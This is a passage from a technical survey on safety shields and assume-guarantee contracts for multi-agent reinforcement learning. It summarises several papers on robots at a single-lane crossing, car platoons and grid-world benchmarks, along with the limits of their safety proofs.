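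The controller uses only the rounded values, so any estimate that satisfies the contract has the same effect as a perfect one. Hsieh and colleagues prove that if the contract always holds, the drones reach their formation from suitable starting positions without coming too close together or drifting too far apart.

The value of a was chosen by sampling 10,000 relative positions in a simulator and fitting contracts that cover 99% or 90% of the estimates. The 99% contract leaves out the worst 1%, which are the errors most likely to cause a collision. If each estimate independently has a 1% chance of breaking the contract, about 63% of runs with 100 estimates contain at least one violation, and the proof does not cover those runs.

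The contract also depends on the weather. As fog thickens, the value of a needed to cover the same share of estimates grows faster than exponentially, and in heavy fog it is too large to meet the conditions of the safety proof. Hsieh's thesis analyses another drone formation with a different error model. In simulations with light fog, the distances between the drones stayed within the calculated bounds. But this analysis also has a limit, because it cannot rule out a collision when the possible error exceeds the planned spacing.

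## Restricting learned agents so that the assumption must hold

An engineer can give robot 2 a shield, a runtime component that blocks unsafe actions, instead of fitting a surrogate or bounding the network's output. If the shield blocks "enter" whenever robot 1 is at its entrance or inside, robot 2 satisfies the hand-written assumption whatever its network computes.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to attach a shield. Pre-shielding removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and post-shielding replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both work during training and after deployment.

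The verifier can then model robot 2 as a machine that takes any permitted action at any time. This model over-approximates every policy that could run behind the shield, so a safety proof based on it covers them all, even a half-trained network that acts almost at random. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states this for Markov decision processes: under a shield, every run of every policy is safe if it starts in a state from which the agents can stay safe. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the network, whose quality affects only how well the robot does its job.

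Shields enforce only safety properties. No single action breaks the promise that robot 2 eventually leaves the crossing, so a shield cannot enforce that promise. It can instead enforce a deadline for leaving, by allowing only "leave" once the remaining time is just long enough to get out.

### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) computes a single shield for all the agents by solving a game between the team and its surroundings. The computation starts with the set of all states in which nothing has gone wrong. It removes each state where no joint action is certain to keep the team in the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The shield permits exactly the joint actions that are certain to keep the team in the remaining set.

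The model for this calculation can be coarse. In one example, two agents move left and right along a strip of cells, and the model records only the distance between them. If they are adjacent and one tries to move onto the other's cell, the shield makes it stay where it is. During training, that agent also receives a penalty. When several corrections are possible, the shield picks one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

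Such a shield has to monitor and correct every agent's choice at every step, so the agents need constant communication with it. The time to compute it also grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce this time by using several smaller shields, each covering part of the state space, but Brorholt and colleagues point out that this helps only if few agents ever interact.

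### Why separate shields can keep both robots out

Suppose instead that each robot has its own shield and both robots are at their entrances. They collide only if both enter, so a joint shield would permit the other three combinations of moves. A separate shield for robot 1 must keep it safe against any move by robot 2, so it cannot permit "enter", and neither can robot 2's shield. If crossing takes several steps, robot 1 cannot enter even when robot 2 is away, because robot 2 could arrive and enter before robot 1 has left. The same applies to robot 2, so the shields prevent collisions but neither robot ever crosses.

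Separate shields are safe only if every combination of the actions they permit is safe. The set of all these combinations is called a rectangle. For example, the shields could let robot 1 enter or wait while requiring robot 2 to wait. At the crossing, every combination is safe except both robots entering. These three safe combinations do not form a rectangle, so separate shields must forbid at least one of them.

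Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), split a joint shield into separate ones by building a rectangle for each state. Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries adding actions for each agent in turn, keeping each one only if every new combination is safe. If it starts with both robots waiting, it can add "enter" for robot 1, but it must then reject "enter" for robot 2 because both robots could enter together. Robot 1 gets the right of way only because the algorithm considered it first.

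The resulting shields need no communication while the robots run. But the algorithm takes the joint shield as input, so the amount of computation is still exponential.

### Shields that rely on one another in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the joint shield by using the assume-guarantee chain from the proof rules. They number the agents and give each a safety property. The tool computes the shield for agent i under the assumption that all lower-numbered agents satisfy their properties, using a small model with only the variables agent i observes. They prove that the shields together enforce all the properties if they always leave the team at least one joint action.

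The proof takes the agents in order, starting with agent 1, whose shield requires no assumptions. The tool computes each later shield against every behaviour consistent with the earlier agents' properties, which includes everything the real agents can do behind their shields.

At the crossing, robot 2 comes first in the order. Its shield blocks "enter" unless robot 1 is away, and this requires no assumption about robot 1. Robot 1's shield relies on that restriction, so it only has to block "enter" while robot 2 is inside. Both robots can now cross.

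The main case study is a platoon of cars, numbered from the back. Every second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates, observing only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It must keep that gap between 0 and 200 metres. A car cannot ensure this alone, because the car behind may hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance. A shield exists if each car may assume that the car behind never hits it. The last car has no car behind it, so the chain of assumptions and guarantees starts there.

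Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. A separate shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a ten-car platoon could use copies of it.

Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as an art. Their theorem also requires a fixed order, so two agents cannot rely on each other's guarantees.

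### Training the shielded agents in sequence

The shields also make training easier. Once no car can be hit from behind, a car's observations depend only on the cars in front of it. Brorholt and colleagues can therefore train the cars one at a time, starting at the front. By the time a car trains, the cars ahead already follow their final policies, so it meets the same distribution of situations in training as in the finished platoon. This works only if the agents' dependencies contain no cycle.

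Brorholt and colleagues also prove that if each round of training finds its agent's unique best policy, the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without another doing worse. The team's total cost can still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimises only its own cost.

A second case study has ten chemical production units that supply one another and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers may not run empty. One of those two units cannot guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier cannot meet the highest possible demand. Every unit therefore guarantees that it never runs empty, so the units downstream can rely on it. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

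The table compares the costs, where lower is better. MAPPO is a standard algorithm for training several agents together.

| Method | Shielded | Platoon | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted actions | yes | 71,871 | – |
| One policy for all agents | yes | slightly below random | 292 |
| Agents trained in sequence | yes | 26,435 | 172 |
| Best MAPPO policy | no | 16,854 | 291 |

The platoon's cost is the sum of nine gaps over 100 seconds, which works out to an average gap of about 29 metres for the policies trained in sequence and about 80 metres for random permitted actions. The best MAPPO policy kept a smaller gap, 19 metres or less, by risking a crash. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe states, while the shielded platoon policies had no violations.

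### Certifying a whole contract at once

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for an order. Their contracts give each agent a local obligation, which is a safety property in temporal logic, and each agent may assume that all the others keep theirs. To make this circular reliance sound, the method certifies all the obligations together:

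1. Check that the obligations together imply the safety property required of the whole team.
2. Translate each obligation into a safety automaton, which enters a bad state once the obligation is irreparably broken.
3. Combine the model of the environment with all the automata. Each state of this product records the state of the environment and the current state of every automaton.
4. Start with all the product states. Remove those in which an automaton is in a bad state, and those that have no rectangle of actions certain to lead to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes.
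5. If the initial state remains, the contract is certified. Choose one rectangle for each remaining state and give each agent its own side of it. This list of permitted actions is the agent's mask.

The set left after step 4 is called a greatest fixed point because it is the largest set that another round of removals would leave unchanged.

The soundness proof is an induction over time, as with the earlier circular rule. The team starts in the remaining set. Whatever action each agent picks from its mask, the joint action belongs to the chosen rectangle, so the next state is also in the set. No automaton ever reaches a bad state, so all the obligations hold, and so does the team's safety property.

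When both robots are at their entrances, there are two largest rectangles. In the first, robot 1 may enter or wait while robot 2 must wait, and in the second the roles are swapped. Without a further obligation, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks one. An obligation that robot 2 never enters while robot 1 is at its entrance leaves only the first rectangle, and the same obligation with the robots swapped leaves only the second. The choice affects the team's reward if, for example, robot 2 carries more urgent goods.

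The crossing's usability therefore does not come from the extra obligations. A rectangle may contain just one action for each agent, so step 4 keeps a state exactly when some joint action is certain to keep the team in the set. A joint shield for the same obligations would leave the same set of states. The obligations then help determine which safe combinations the separate masks preserve.

### The pressure-plate example

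In one of the test environments, a runner must pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door is open only while another agent, its holder, stands on a pressure plate. The safety property is that, until the team reaches the goal, the runner has a way back whenever it is in or past a doorway.

If the holders may step off their plates at any time, the runner could be trapped behind a closed door. The ordinary shield that Adalat and colleagues use for comparison therefore keeps the runner out of both doorways, which prevents it from reaching the goal. Their contract instead requires each holder not to leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and requires the runner to satisfy the original safety property. The runner's mask can then let it cross while the door is open.

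This contract does not need circular reasoning. A holder can stay on its plate whatever the others do, so the promises can be ordered with the holders first and the runner last. The method of Brorholt and colleagues should be able to handle it too.

### Choosing a contract during training

Two contracts can be equally safe and still lead to very different rewards. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training and then choose among them as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner tries several options to find out which one pays best. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the program records the team's average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

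average reward + β√(ln(1 + N)/N_C).

N_C is the number of blocks trained under contract C, and N is the larger of 1 and the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its weight. Results become outdated as the agents improve, so each block's weight in the averages and counts falls by 5% every time another block ends.

The program changes contracts only between episodes, because a state that is safe under one contract may lie outside the certified set of another. Since every contract in the library is certified, a bad choice can reduce reward but does not compromise safety. Adalat and colleagues prove that restricting agents to the library does not lower the best reward they can safely achieve, provided that one of its contracts permits an optimal safe policy. They do not prove that the search will find that contract or that training will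 find the policy.

### Results in six environments

The table shows how many contracts the search considered and how many it certified. The last column gives the number of retained contracts with obligations stricter than the team's safety property.

| Environment | Learning agents | Considered | Certified | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector (routes on a grid) | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
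| Flatland (trains on a single track) | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-based foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure plate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

Adalat and colleagues report that the search covered up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390, but the two figures come from different environments. In the pressure-plate environment, the search considered only two candidates, so it hardly tested whether the method can find useful promises by itself.

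The search also limited formulas to depth 2, where a basic fact has depth 1. A typical candidate is that some basic fact is always true. People had designed the basic facts for each environment. In Flatland, for example, one fact is that a train has yielded correctly to another train. People had therefore done much of the work of inventing a useful promise before the search began.

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods, with three runs for each setting. In the three environments where ordinary separate shields could enforce the safety property, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones and approached the results of a centrally controlled team. In the other three environments, no such separate shields existed. The results support the claim that joint certification preserves useful behaviour, but only for teams of two or three agents.

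### The cost of certification

Once the agents have their masks, they can act without a central controller. Certification, however, brings back state explosion because it uses the product of the environment's full state space and every automaton. For five robots on the 20 by 20 grid, with just two states in each robot's automaton besides the bad one, this product has about 3 × 10¹⁴ states.

The two platoon experiments illustrate the difference. Adalat and colleagues controlled two cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps up to 20. Brorholt and colleagues controlled nine, with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps up to 200 metres. Adalat and colleagues found that choosing contracts added negligible time to training, but they did not count the time needed to build the library.

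An owner can retrain a network without needing a new certificate, because the certificate does not refer to the network. A change to the robots' movements, the layout or the obligations does require a new one.

### What the model must include

A shield is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Melcer and colleagues (2022) note that the model can leave out rewards, walls and other details, as long as it captures every sequence of safety-relevant events that can occur. Adalat and colleagues require a finite model that preserves the possible next states and the truth of every proposition used in the obligations. If a waiting robot stays still in the model but can slide forward on a wet floor in reality, the masks may permit a collision.

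Adding the slide to the model may leave the robot with no permitted action, because certification requires every possible outcome to be safe, however unlikely. Some shields instead permit actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields on an agent that can slip into lava. The shields prevented all but a small number of accidents from the start of training.

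For cases where no suitable model is available, *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, proposes learning the shield for cooperative teams that can observe the whole state. An assume-guarantee proof that relied on a learned shield would also need evidence that the shield had learned the right restrictions.

### What each agent must be able to see

Each agent must also be able to work out its mask from its observations. Robot 2's mask depends on whether robot 1 is at its entrance. If a wall hides that entrance and robot 2 has no other information, its shield can permit only actions that are safe whether or not robot 1 is there, so robot 2 may never enter. Adalat and colleagues state this requirement as a separate condition, since a certified contract alone is not enough for agents to run without communication.

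*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the shields fix agent 1's action, agent 2 cannot know whether to match it. If they fix agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it or differ as the state requires, so both states are safe. The number of combinations of such choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so the paper uses a logic solver to search for one that works. Finding separate shields is undecidable in general when agents observe different things, and the algorithm sometimes fails even though suitable shields exist.

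In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), each shield uses the history of its agent's observations to track which situations are still possible. Yang and Yoshida tested this with three agents that chose at random among the permitted actions on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield failed when no action was guaranteed to be safe.

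| Shield | Sight in cells | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield often made the agents stay put. The permissive shield let many more agents reach their targets, but it failed in about two out of five runs when their sight range was one cell. A real robot must still act when its shield fails, and the guarantee does not cover that action, so the zeros in the collision column do not show that the permissive shield would keep real robots safe.

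### Shields on every agent that others rely on

It is safe to let robot 1 enter only because robot 2's shield makes robot 2 wait. If another company's robot arrives without that shield, or with a different contract, the certificate no longer applies. Adalat and colleagues therefore require all agents to use the same certified contract throughout an episode. Melcer and colleagues' 2024 method also assumes that every agent follows the protocol the method generates.

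An agent doesn't need the others' cooperation if its shield guards against their worst possible behaviour. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests such a shield on an agent that has to reach a goal while avoiding a moving adversary. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught. This approach works when the agent has room to escape, but at the single-lane crossing it again produces separate shields that never let either robot enter.

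## Training agents to meet their part of a contract

A shield makes an agent keep its contract by blocking actions, whatever its policy has learned. An engineer can also write the contract first and train the policy to keep it. The agent then trains in environments that satisfy the assumption and earns reward for meeting the guarantee. Training can fall short, so someone still has to establish how well the trained policy keeps its part of the contract.

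### Learning against the worst permitted neighbour

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) turns each contract into a game. One player controls the agent and tries to satisfy the guarantee. The opponent controls the agent's neighbours and tries to prevent this, using only behaviour that the assumption allows. The agent can therefore train before its neighbours' policies exist.

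Each agent's task is a finite automaton that reads labels such as "inside" or "away" and accepts once the task is complete. An agent sees its own state and the progress of its neighbours' automata, but not its neighbours' exact states. At the crossing, robot 1 might know that robot 2 is inside but not how fast it is moving. Finding the best policies under such limited information is NP-hard for a fixed number of steps and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the worst about everything the agent cannot see.

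Let v₁(n, s₁) be the probability of success that agent 1 can secure within n steps from state s₁. It also depends on the states of both automata, which the formula leaves out for brevity. It is 1 if both automata have accepted, and 0 if no steps remain and they have not. Otherwise,

v₁(n + 1, s₁) = min over ℓ, max over a, min over s₂ of Σ P(s₁′ | s₁, a, s₂) · v₁(n, s₁′).

The opponent picks a label ℓ that agent 2's automaton allows next. Agent 1 then picks an action a, and the opponent picks agent 2's exact state s₂ from the states labelled ℓ. The sum averages over agent 1's possible next states s₁′. The same calculation with the agents swapped gives v₂. Kazemi and colleagues prove that both agents complete their tasks with probability at least v₁ × v₂.

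Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because each is a worst case over the other agent's behaviour and the model draws the random parts of the two agents' moves independently at each step. If each agent can guarantee success with probability at least 0.95, both succeed with probability at least 0.9025. A gust of wind that pushes both robots at once would violate the independence condition.

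An engineer who knows something about a neighbour's movements can add an over-approximation of them to the game. The opponent must then also respect that model, so the bound can rise but cannot fall.

### Tasks without a deadline

When safety contracts rely on each other, Kazemi and colleagues use the usual induction over time. The game fits this induction if the automaton leaves out every step that breaks the assumption. The automaton can handle a deadline the same way, by counting steps and leaving out any that make the deadline impossible to meet. If there is no deadline, however, the opponent can postpone agent 2's task forever without breaking a rule, so v₁ is 0 and the bound is correct but useless.

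Kazemi and colleagues also derive a bound for tasks without a deadline by testing each agent only against runs in which its neighbour eventually succeeds, but this bound is not sound. Suppose two robots each have a gate at their entrance that starts open with probability 0.1 and otherwise opens only after the other robot has crossed. Each robot can cross with certainty if the other eventually crosses, so the bound is 1 × 1 = 1. But neither robot ever crosses if both gates start closed, so the true probability that both cross is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

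### What survives imperfect training

To solve the game without knowing the transition probabilities, Kazemi and colleagues use minimax-Q learning. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every move a in every state s and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ · opt Q(s′, a′)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. The operator opt takes the largest value over the next moves a′ if the agent moves next, and the smallest if the opponent does. The estimates converge to the true values if rewards are bounded, the program tries every move in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

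No finite training run meets these conditions exactly. The theorem also covers only tables with a separate entry for each state and move, but the larger experiments used neural networks.

If an agent's policy is not optimal, the agent succeeds less often, but the product bound still holds if we calculate it from that policy's worst case. If the learned opponent is too weak, we overestimate the agent's worst-case success probability, and the resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold. Suppose the worst permitted neighbour would cut each of two agents' success probability to 0.7, but the learned opponents only found ways to cut it to 0.95. Multiplying the estimates gives a bound of 0.90, when the sound bound is 0.49.

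A guarantee therefore requires a sound calculation of the neighbour's worst-case behaviour, but not an optimal policy. An engineer can freeze the trained policy and have a model checker find the neighbour's most harmful response. This requires a model of the agent's dynamics and, for a neural policy, a table of the policy's actions or sound bounds on them.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using a laptop:

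- Two agents had to swap places on a 4 by 3 grid without colliding. All moves were deterministic, so a pair of policies either always succeeded or always failed, and training found a pair that succeeded.
- Sixteen heated rooms in a ring each had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at least once.
- Nine traffic lights each had to keep their queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. Neighbouring lights communicated only whether their queue was below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20.

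Since the agents in each task were alike, they could all use copies of one policy. Training took ten minutes for each of the first two tasks and 100 minutes for the traffic lights. Kazemi and colleagues estimated the success probabilities by simulating the learned policies together, with 1,000 runs per checkpoint for the rooms and lights. These simulations measure how the copies perform together, not with every neighbour the assumption allows. The product bound would also weaken with more agents. If each of the 16 rooms could guarantee a success probability of 0.99, the product would be 0.85.

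### Assuming that the partner probably succeeds

Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, put a probability in each promise. Two agents share a reward, and each has its own specification, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The planner for agent 1 works as follows:

- It assumes that agent 2 follows some unknown policy that meets agent 2's specification with probability at least 1 − δ₂.
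- It considers only policies for agent 1 that meet agent 1's specification with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- Among these, it picks the one with the highest shared reward against the worst policy that agent 2 might have.

Agent 2's planner does the same with the roles swapped. By the union bound, the agents meet both specifications with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Each planner's reward is also a lower bound on the reward the pair will receive, because the partner's actual policy is one of those the planner considered.

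Kalagarla and colleagues call the two promises consistent because each agent's guarantee is the other's assumption. Consistency alone would not prove that either promise holds, so Adalat and colleagues certify mutual obligations jointly.

Kalagarla and colleagues' result is sound for a simpler reason. Their agents move independently, and each specification concerns only one agent's run, so agent 1 meets its specification with the same probability whatever agent 2 does. Neither guarantee depends on the other, so the reasoning is not circular. Only the reward calculation uses the assumption.

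This independence also limits what the specifications can express. A collision at the crossing depends on both robots' runs, so neither robot's specification can describe it. An engineer could rule out collisions with a timetable that gives each robot its own time slots, but not with a rule that robot 2 waits for robot 1. In the experiments, only the reward discouraged the agents from sharing a cell. They received 2 points per step when they were apart and 1 when they were together.

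The table compares separate planning with a single program for both agents.

| Task | Grid | Joint planning | Separate planning | Reward, joint | Reward, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal | 4 × 4 | 111 s | 2.2 s | 30.95 | 30.29 |
| Reach one goal | 8 × 8 | 34,181 s | 57 s | 38.95 | 38.40 |
| Visit two goals in order | 4 × 4 | 427 s | 3.6 s | 32.00 | 31.56 |
| Visit two goals in order | 6 × 6 | 12,394 s | 18 s | 36.00 | 35.94 |

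Separate planning was 51 to 686 times faster and earned at least 97.8% of the best reward. That percentage is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because any two policies would earn at least half of the maximum in these tasks. The method also plans by solving linear programs with known transition probabilities rather than learning, and Kalagarla and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

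### Contracts for the steps of a team task

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) write contracts for the steps of a task and decide during training which agent takes on each step. In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as in chess. The king must reach a throne, and pressing coloured plates opens gates. An automaton describes the task. Its arrows are labelled with events such as "yellow plate pressed", and it includes two alternative routes to the throne.

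The same event can occur more than once. At first only the knight can reach the yellow plate, because it can jump over walls. Later the rook has to press the yellow plate while the knight holds down the blue one. Klukas and Neary therefore index each event by the automaton state in which it occurs, so that they can assign the first press to the knight and the second to the rook.

Each indexed event then gets a small automaton of its own with three states:

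- *Armed* means that the team may still need the event later.
- *Active* means that the event can happen now.
- *Resolved* means that the team can no longer need it.

This automaton follows only its own event and those that change its state. Klukas and Neary prove that all the small automata running together reproduce the team's automaton exactly, provided that the team's automaton is deterministic and has a single final state, and that every state is reachable and has a path to the final one. The proof works because every unfinished state of the task has at least one active event, and each event is active in only one state. The states of the small automata therefore identify the state of the whole task. Earlier methods had to search through possible divisions of a task and check whether each one preserved it.

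A contract lists one or more indexed events, their automaton, a time limit and a required success probability for each event, and rules for choosing the next event. The agent that takes on an event may assume that the event starts in a state the previous event could have left the team in, and that all agents without a part in the event stay idle. The agent must complete the event within the time limit with at least the required probability from every such starting state.

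Because the team attempts one event at a time, these probabilities multiply along a route. If each of six events succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability of about 0.94. Each guarantee covers every state in which the previous event can end, so the calculation does not require the events to be independent, and an owner can replace the policy for one event without rechecking the others.

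### Reassigning events during training

At the start, nobody knows which agent is best at which event. The training algorithm, IHA-MARL, finds out by repeating three steps:

1. An optimisation program chooses a route, an agent for each event and the required success probabilities. It looks for the combination that meets the team's target with the least total improvement over the current policies.
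2. The algorithm trains up to ten of the chosen policies that fall short of their requirements.
3. It estimates each policy's success probability from 128 test episodes and returns to step 1.

In the maze, the program first chose the upper route. After about 940,000 training steps, the king's estimated success rate was 1% for pressing the yellow plate and 55% for reaching the throne, so the program switched to the lower route. It later assigned the first blue-plate event on that route to the knight, and the event's estimated success rate rose from 0 to 99%. By the end, each of the route's six events had an estimated success rate of at least 98%, and the product of the six was about 96%. The trained team completed the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary report.

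### Observed success and measured speed

On three other benchmarks, every team trained with IHA-MARL reached 100% success in its final evaluation, with five training seeds per benchmark. In two of the benchmarks, agents press buttons in a grid, and in the third, two cooks prepare soup together.

This result was observed, not proved. Each seed had 50 final test episodes, and a team that succeeds in all 50 could still fail in up to about 6% of runs, at 95% confidence. Klukas and Neary say that their estimates for individual events are not certified either. A contract requires success from the worst permitted starting state, while the tests average over sampled ones. Even if each of the six policies in the maze had succeeded in all 128 tests, lower bounds on their individual success probabilities that jointly hold with 95% confidence would support a team success probability of only about 80%.

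Despite these doubts, the composition theorem still holds, so the team meets its target if every policy meets its contract. However, the experiments do not prove that the trained policies meet their contracts.

Klukas and Neary also timed the training loop against three baselines: one that gives every agent the whole task, one that uses a fixed decomposition, and one that chooses among ten decompositions. The table gives median times in seconds.

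| Benchmark | IHA-MARL | Fastest baseline | Slowest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.10 | 10.20 | 10.77 |
| Four Buttons | 1.89 | 14.09 | 15.70 |
| Asymmetric Advantages (cooking) | 132 | 1,369 | 1,447 |

The baselines took roughly 7 to 11 times as long, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the contracts, because IHA-MARL stored its policies in tables while the baselines trained neural networks. The timing runs used three seeds and stopped at a nominal 100,000 steps, though the programs counted steps differently. Klukas and Neary point out that these runs measure neither the time needed to reach a given success rate nor the speedup over full training.

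### When idle agents get in the way

The contracts also require that agents with no part in an event, while idle, do not change the environment or affect how the active agents move. The maze satisfies this condition because several pieces can share a cell, so an idle piece never blocks another. A piece that idles on a plate keeps it pressed, but the model records the plate as part of the environment.

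At the single-lane crossing, a robot that idles inside blocks the other one. An engineer could treat this like the plates in the maze, by recording whether the crossing is occupied and adding an event in which robot 2 leaves before robot 1 enters. But some agents cannot idle harmlessly. A car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane, and a hovering drone creates a downdraught. Another company's robot might not stop when the team needs it to.

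The idling condition removes much of the difficulty that assumptions about other agents usually have to address. IHA-MARL assigns a single agent to each event, so no two learned policies ever act at the same time and none has to cope with another's reactions. Working one at a time, the agents sometimes took longer to finish an episode than the baselines, whose agents worked in parallel. Klukas and Neary list parallel contracts and a weaker idling condition as future work.

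### Constraints from a verified abstract model

Agents that act at the same time need constraints that account for one another. Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, takes these from a model that a tool has verified before training. The method, assured multi-agent reinforcement learning, has four stages:

1. List the team's objectives and safety requirements.
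2. Build an abstract Markov decision process that keeps only the details relevant to them, for example rooms and doorways instead of individual grid cells.
3. Use a probabilistic model checker to find abstract policies that meet the requirements, and choose one.
4. Remove every detailed action that would depart from the chosen policy, then train the agents with what remains.

For example, if the abstract policy never sends robot 2 through a certain doorway, robot 2 trains without the action that leads there. Riley states that the method gives no assurance if the knowledge the model is based on is inaccurate.

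El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) build the abstract model automatically in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*. Their algorithm groups states with the same labels into blocks, then splits a block whenever one of its states can make a move that another cannot match. They prove that the resulting model and the detailed one satisfy the same formulas in a probabilistic logic without a "next step" operator or step limits.

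In their experiment, three agents collect flags in a building with cameras and then head for an exit. The detailed model has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for a single agent. At one doorway, a camera catches an agent with probability 0.18, 0.12 or 0.06, depending on how well the agent hides. Training might not teach the agents to hide well, so the safety check uses the highest probability at every doorway. The safety result therefore holds however badly an agent hides, as long as it follows the verified route. The performance check uses the lowest probabilities, so its result holds only if training succeeds.

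Of 1,000 abstract policies for the team, only one met all the requirements. The table compares the model checker's results for that policy with the trained agents' results.

| Property | Required | Abstract model | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera catches agent 1 | below 15% | 0% | 0% |
| A camera catches agent 2 | below 30% | 29.7% | 11.8% |
| A camera catches agent 3 | below 30% | 17.6% | 5.2% |
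| All three agents reach the exit | at least 80% | 83.9% | 83.8% |

El Mqirmi and colleagues used a shield during training to block any action that departed from the chosen policy. When they trained the agents without it, 61% of episodes reached a state that the policy forbids, although the agents' final performance was only slightly worse.

El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off for the final tests, on the grounds that the agents had learned which actions to avoid. Without the shield, nothing forces the networks to follow the verified route. But they also suggest that the agents had not fully learned which actions to avoid once a camera has caught a teammate, because this was rare in training. The proof therefore covers the finished agents only if the shield stays on, or if someone proves that the networks never leave the route.

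## When another agent departs from the assumption

An assumption about robot 2 can stop being true even after an engineer has discharged it. Robot 2's owner may retrain it, it may meet situations unlike those in its tests, or an opponent may steer it into behaviour it rarely shows otherwise. A shield that enforces the assumption covers all three cases if its model of the world is right. A proof from the network's weights covers every input in the analysed block, including those an opponent causes, but it does not cover new weights. Test results are the most fragile support because any of the three cases can undermine them.

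### One retrained agent in a team of five

Suppose five robots have safety contracts that rely on one another. The proof consists of six checks. Five are the triples ⟨Aᵢ⟩ Mᵢ ⟨Gᵢ⟩, one for each robot, and the sixth shows that the guarantees together imply every assumption and the team's safety property. If robot 3's owner retrains it, the engineer only has to recheck robot 3's triple, because the other four triples don't mention robot 3's network and the sixth check involves only formulas.

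If the new network does not satisfy G₃, the engineer can look for a weaker guarantee that it does satisfy, but must then repeat the sixth check with that guarantee. If the weaker guarantee does not imply what robots 2 and 4 assume, the engineer must also weaken their assumptions and recheck their triples. In the worst case, the change spreads to the whole team.

How much of a proof survives also depends on its form:

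| Support for the team's safety | What to redo when robot 3's policy changes |
|---|---|
| A certified shield on every robot | Nothing |
| Written contracts | Robot 3's triple |
| An assumption that AGAR computed from robot 3 | A check that the new robot 3 satisfies the old assumption |
| Joint analysis of each pair of networks | 4 of the 10 pairs |
| One model that contains all five networks | The whole analysis |
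| Tests of the five robots operating together | All the tests |

An assumption from AGAR holds automatically only for the version of robot 3 it was built from, so the new version needs a separate check.

Dewes and Dimitrova found that rechecking one changed agent was fast, but their agents were finite-state machines. For neural policies, Marzari and colleagues list changing environments as an open problem. It also isn't settled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the policy and its environment together, or to a set of possible environments.

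### Agents that learn at the same time

Rechecking works only if the other agents stay fixed in the meantime. Suppose both robots at the crossing wait whenever the other is at its entrance. Robot 1's owner sees in the logs that robot 2 always waits, and trains robot 1 overnight to enter without waiting. Robot 2's owner does the same. Each new policy is safe with the other robot's old policy, and a model checker would confirm it, but the next morning both robots run their new policies and enter together.

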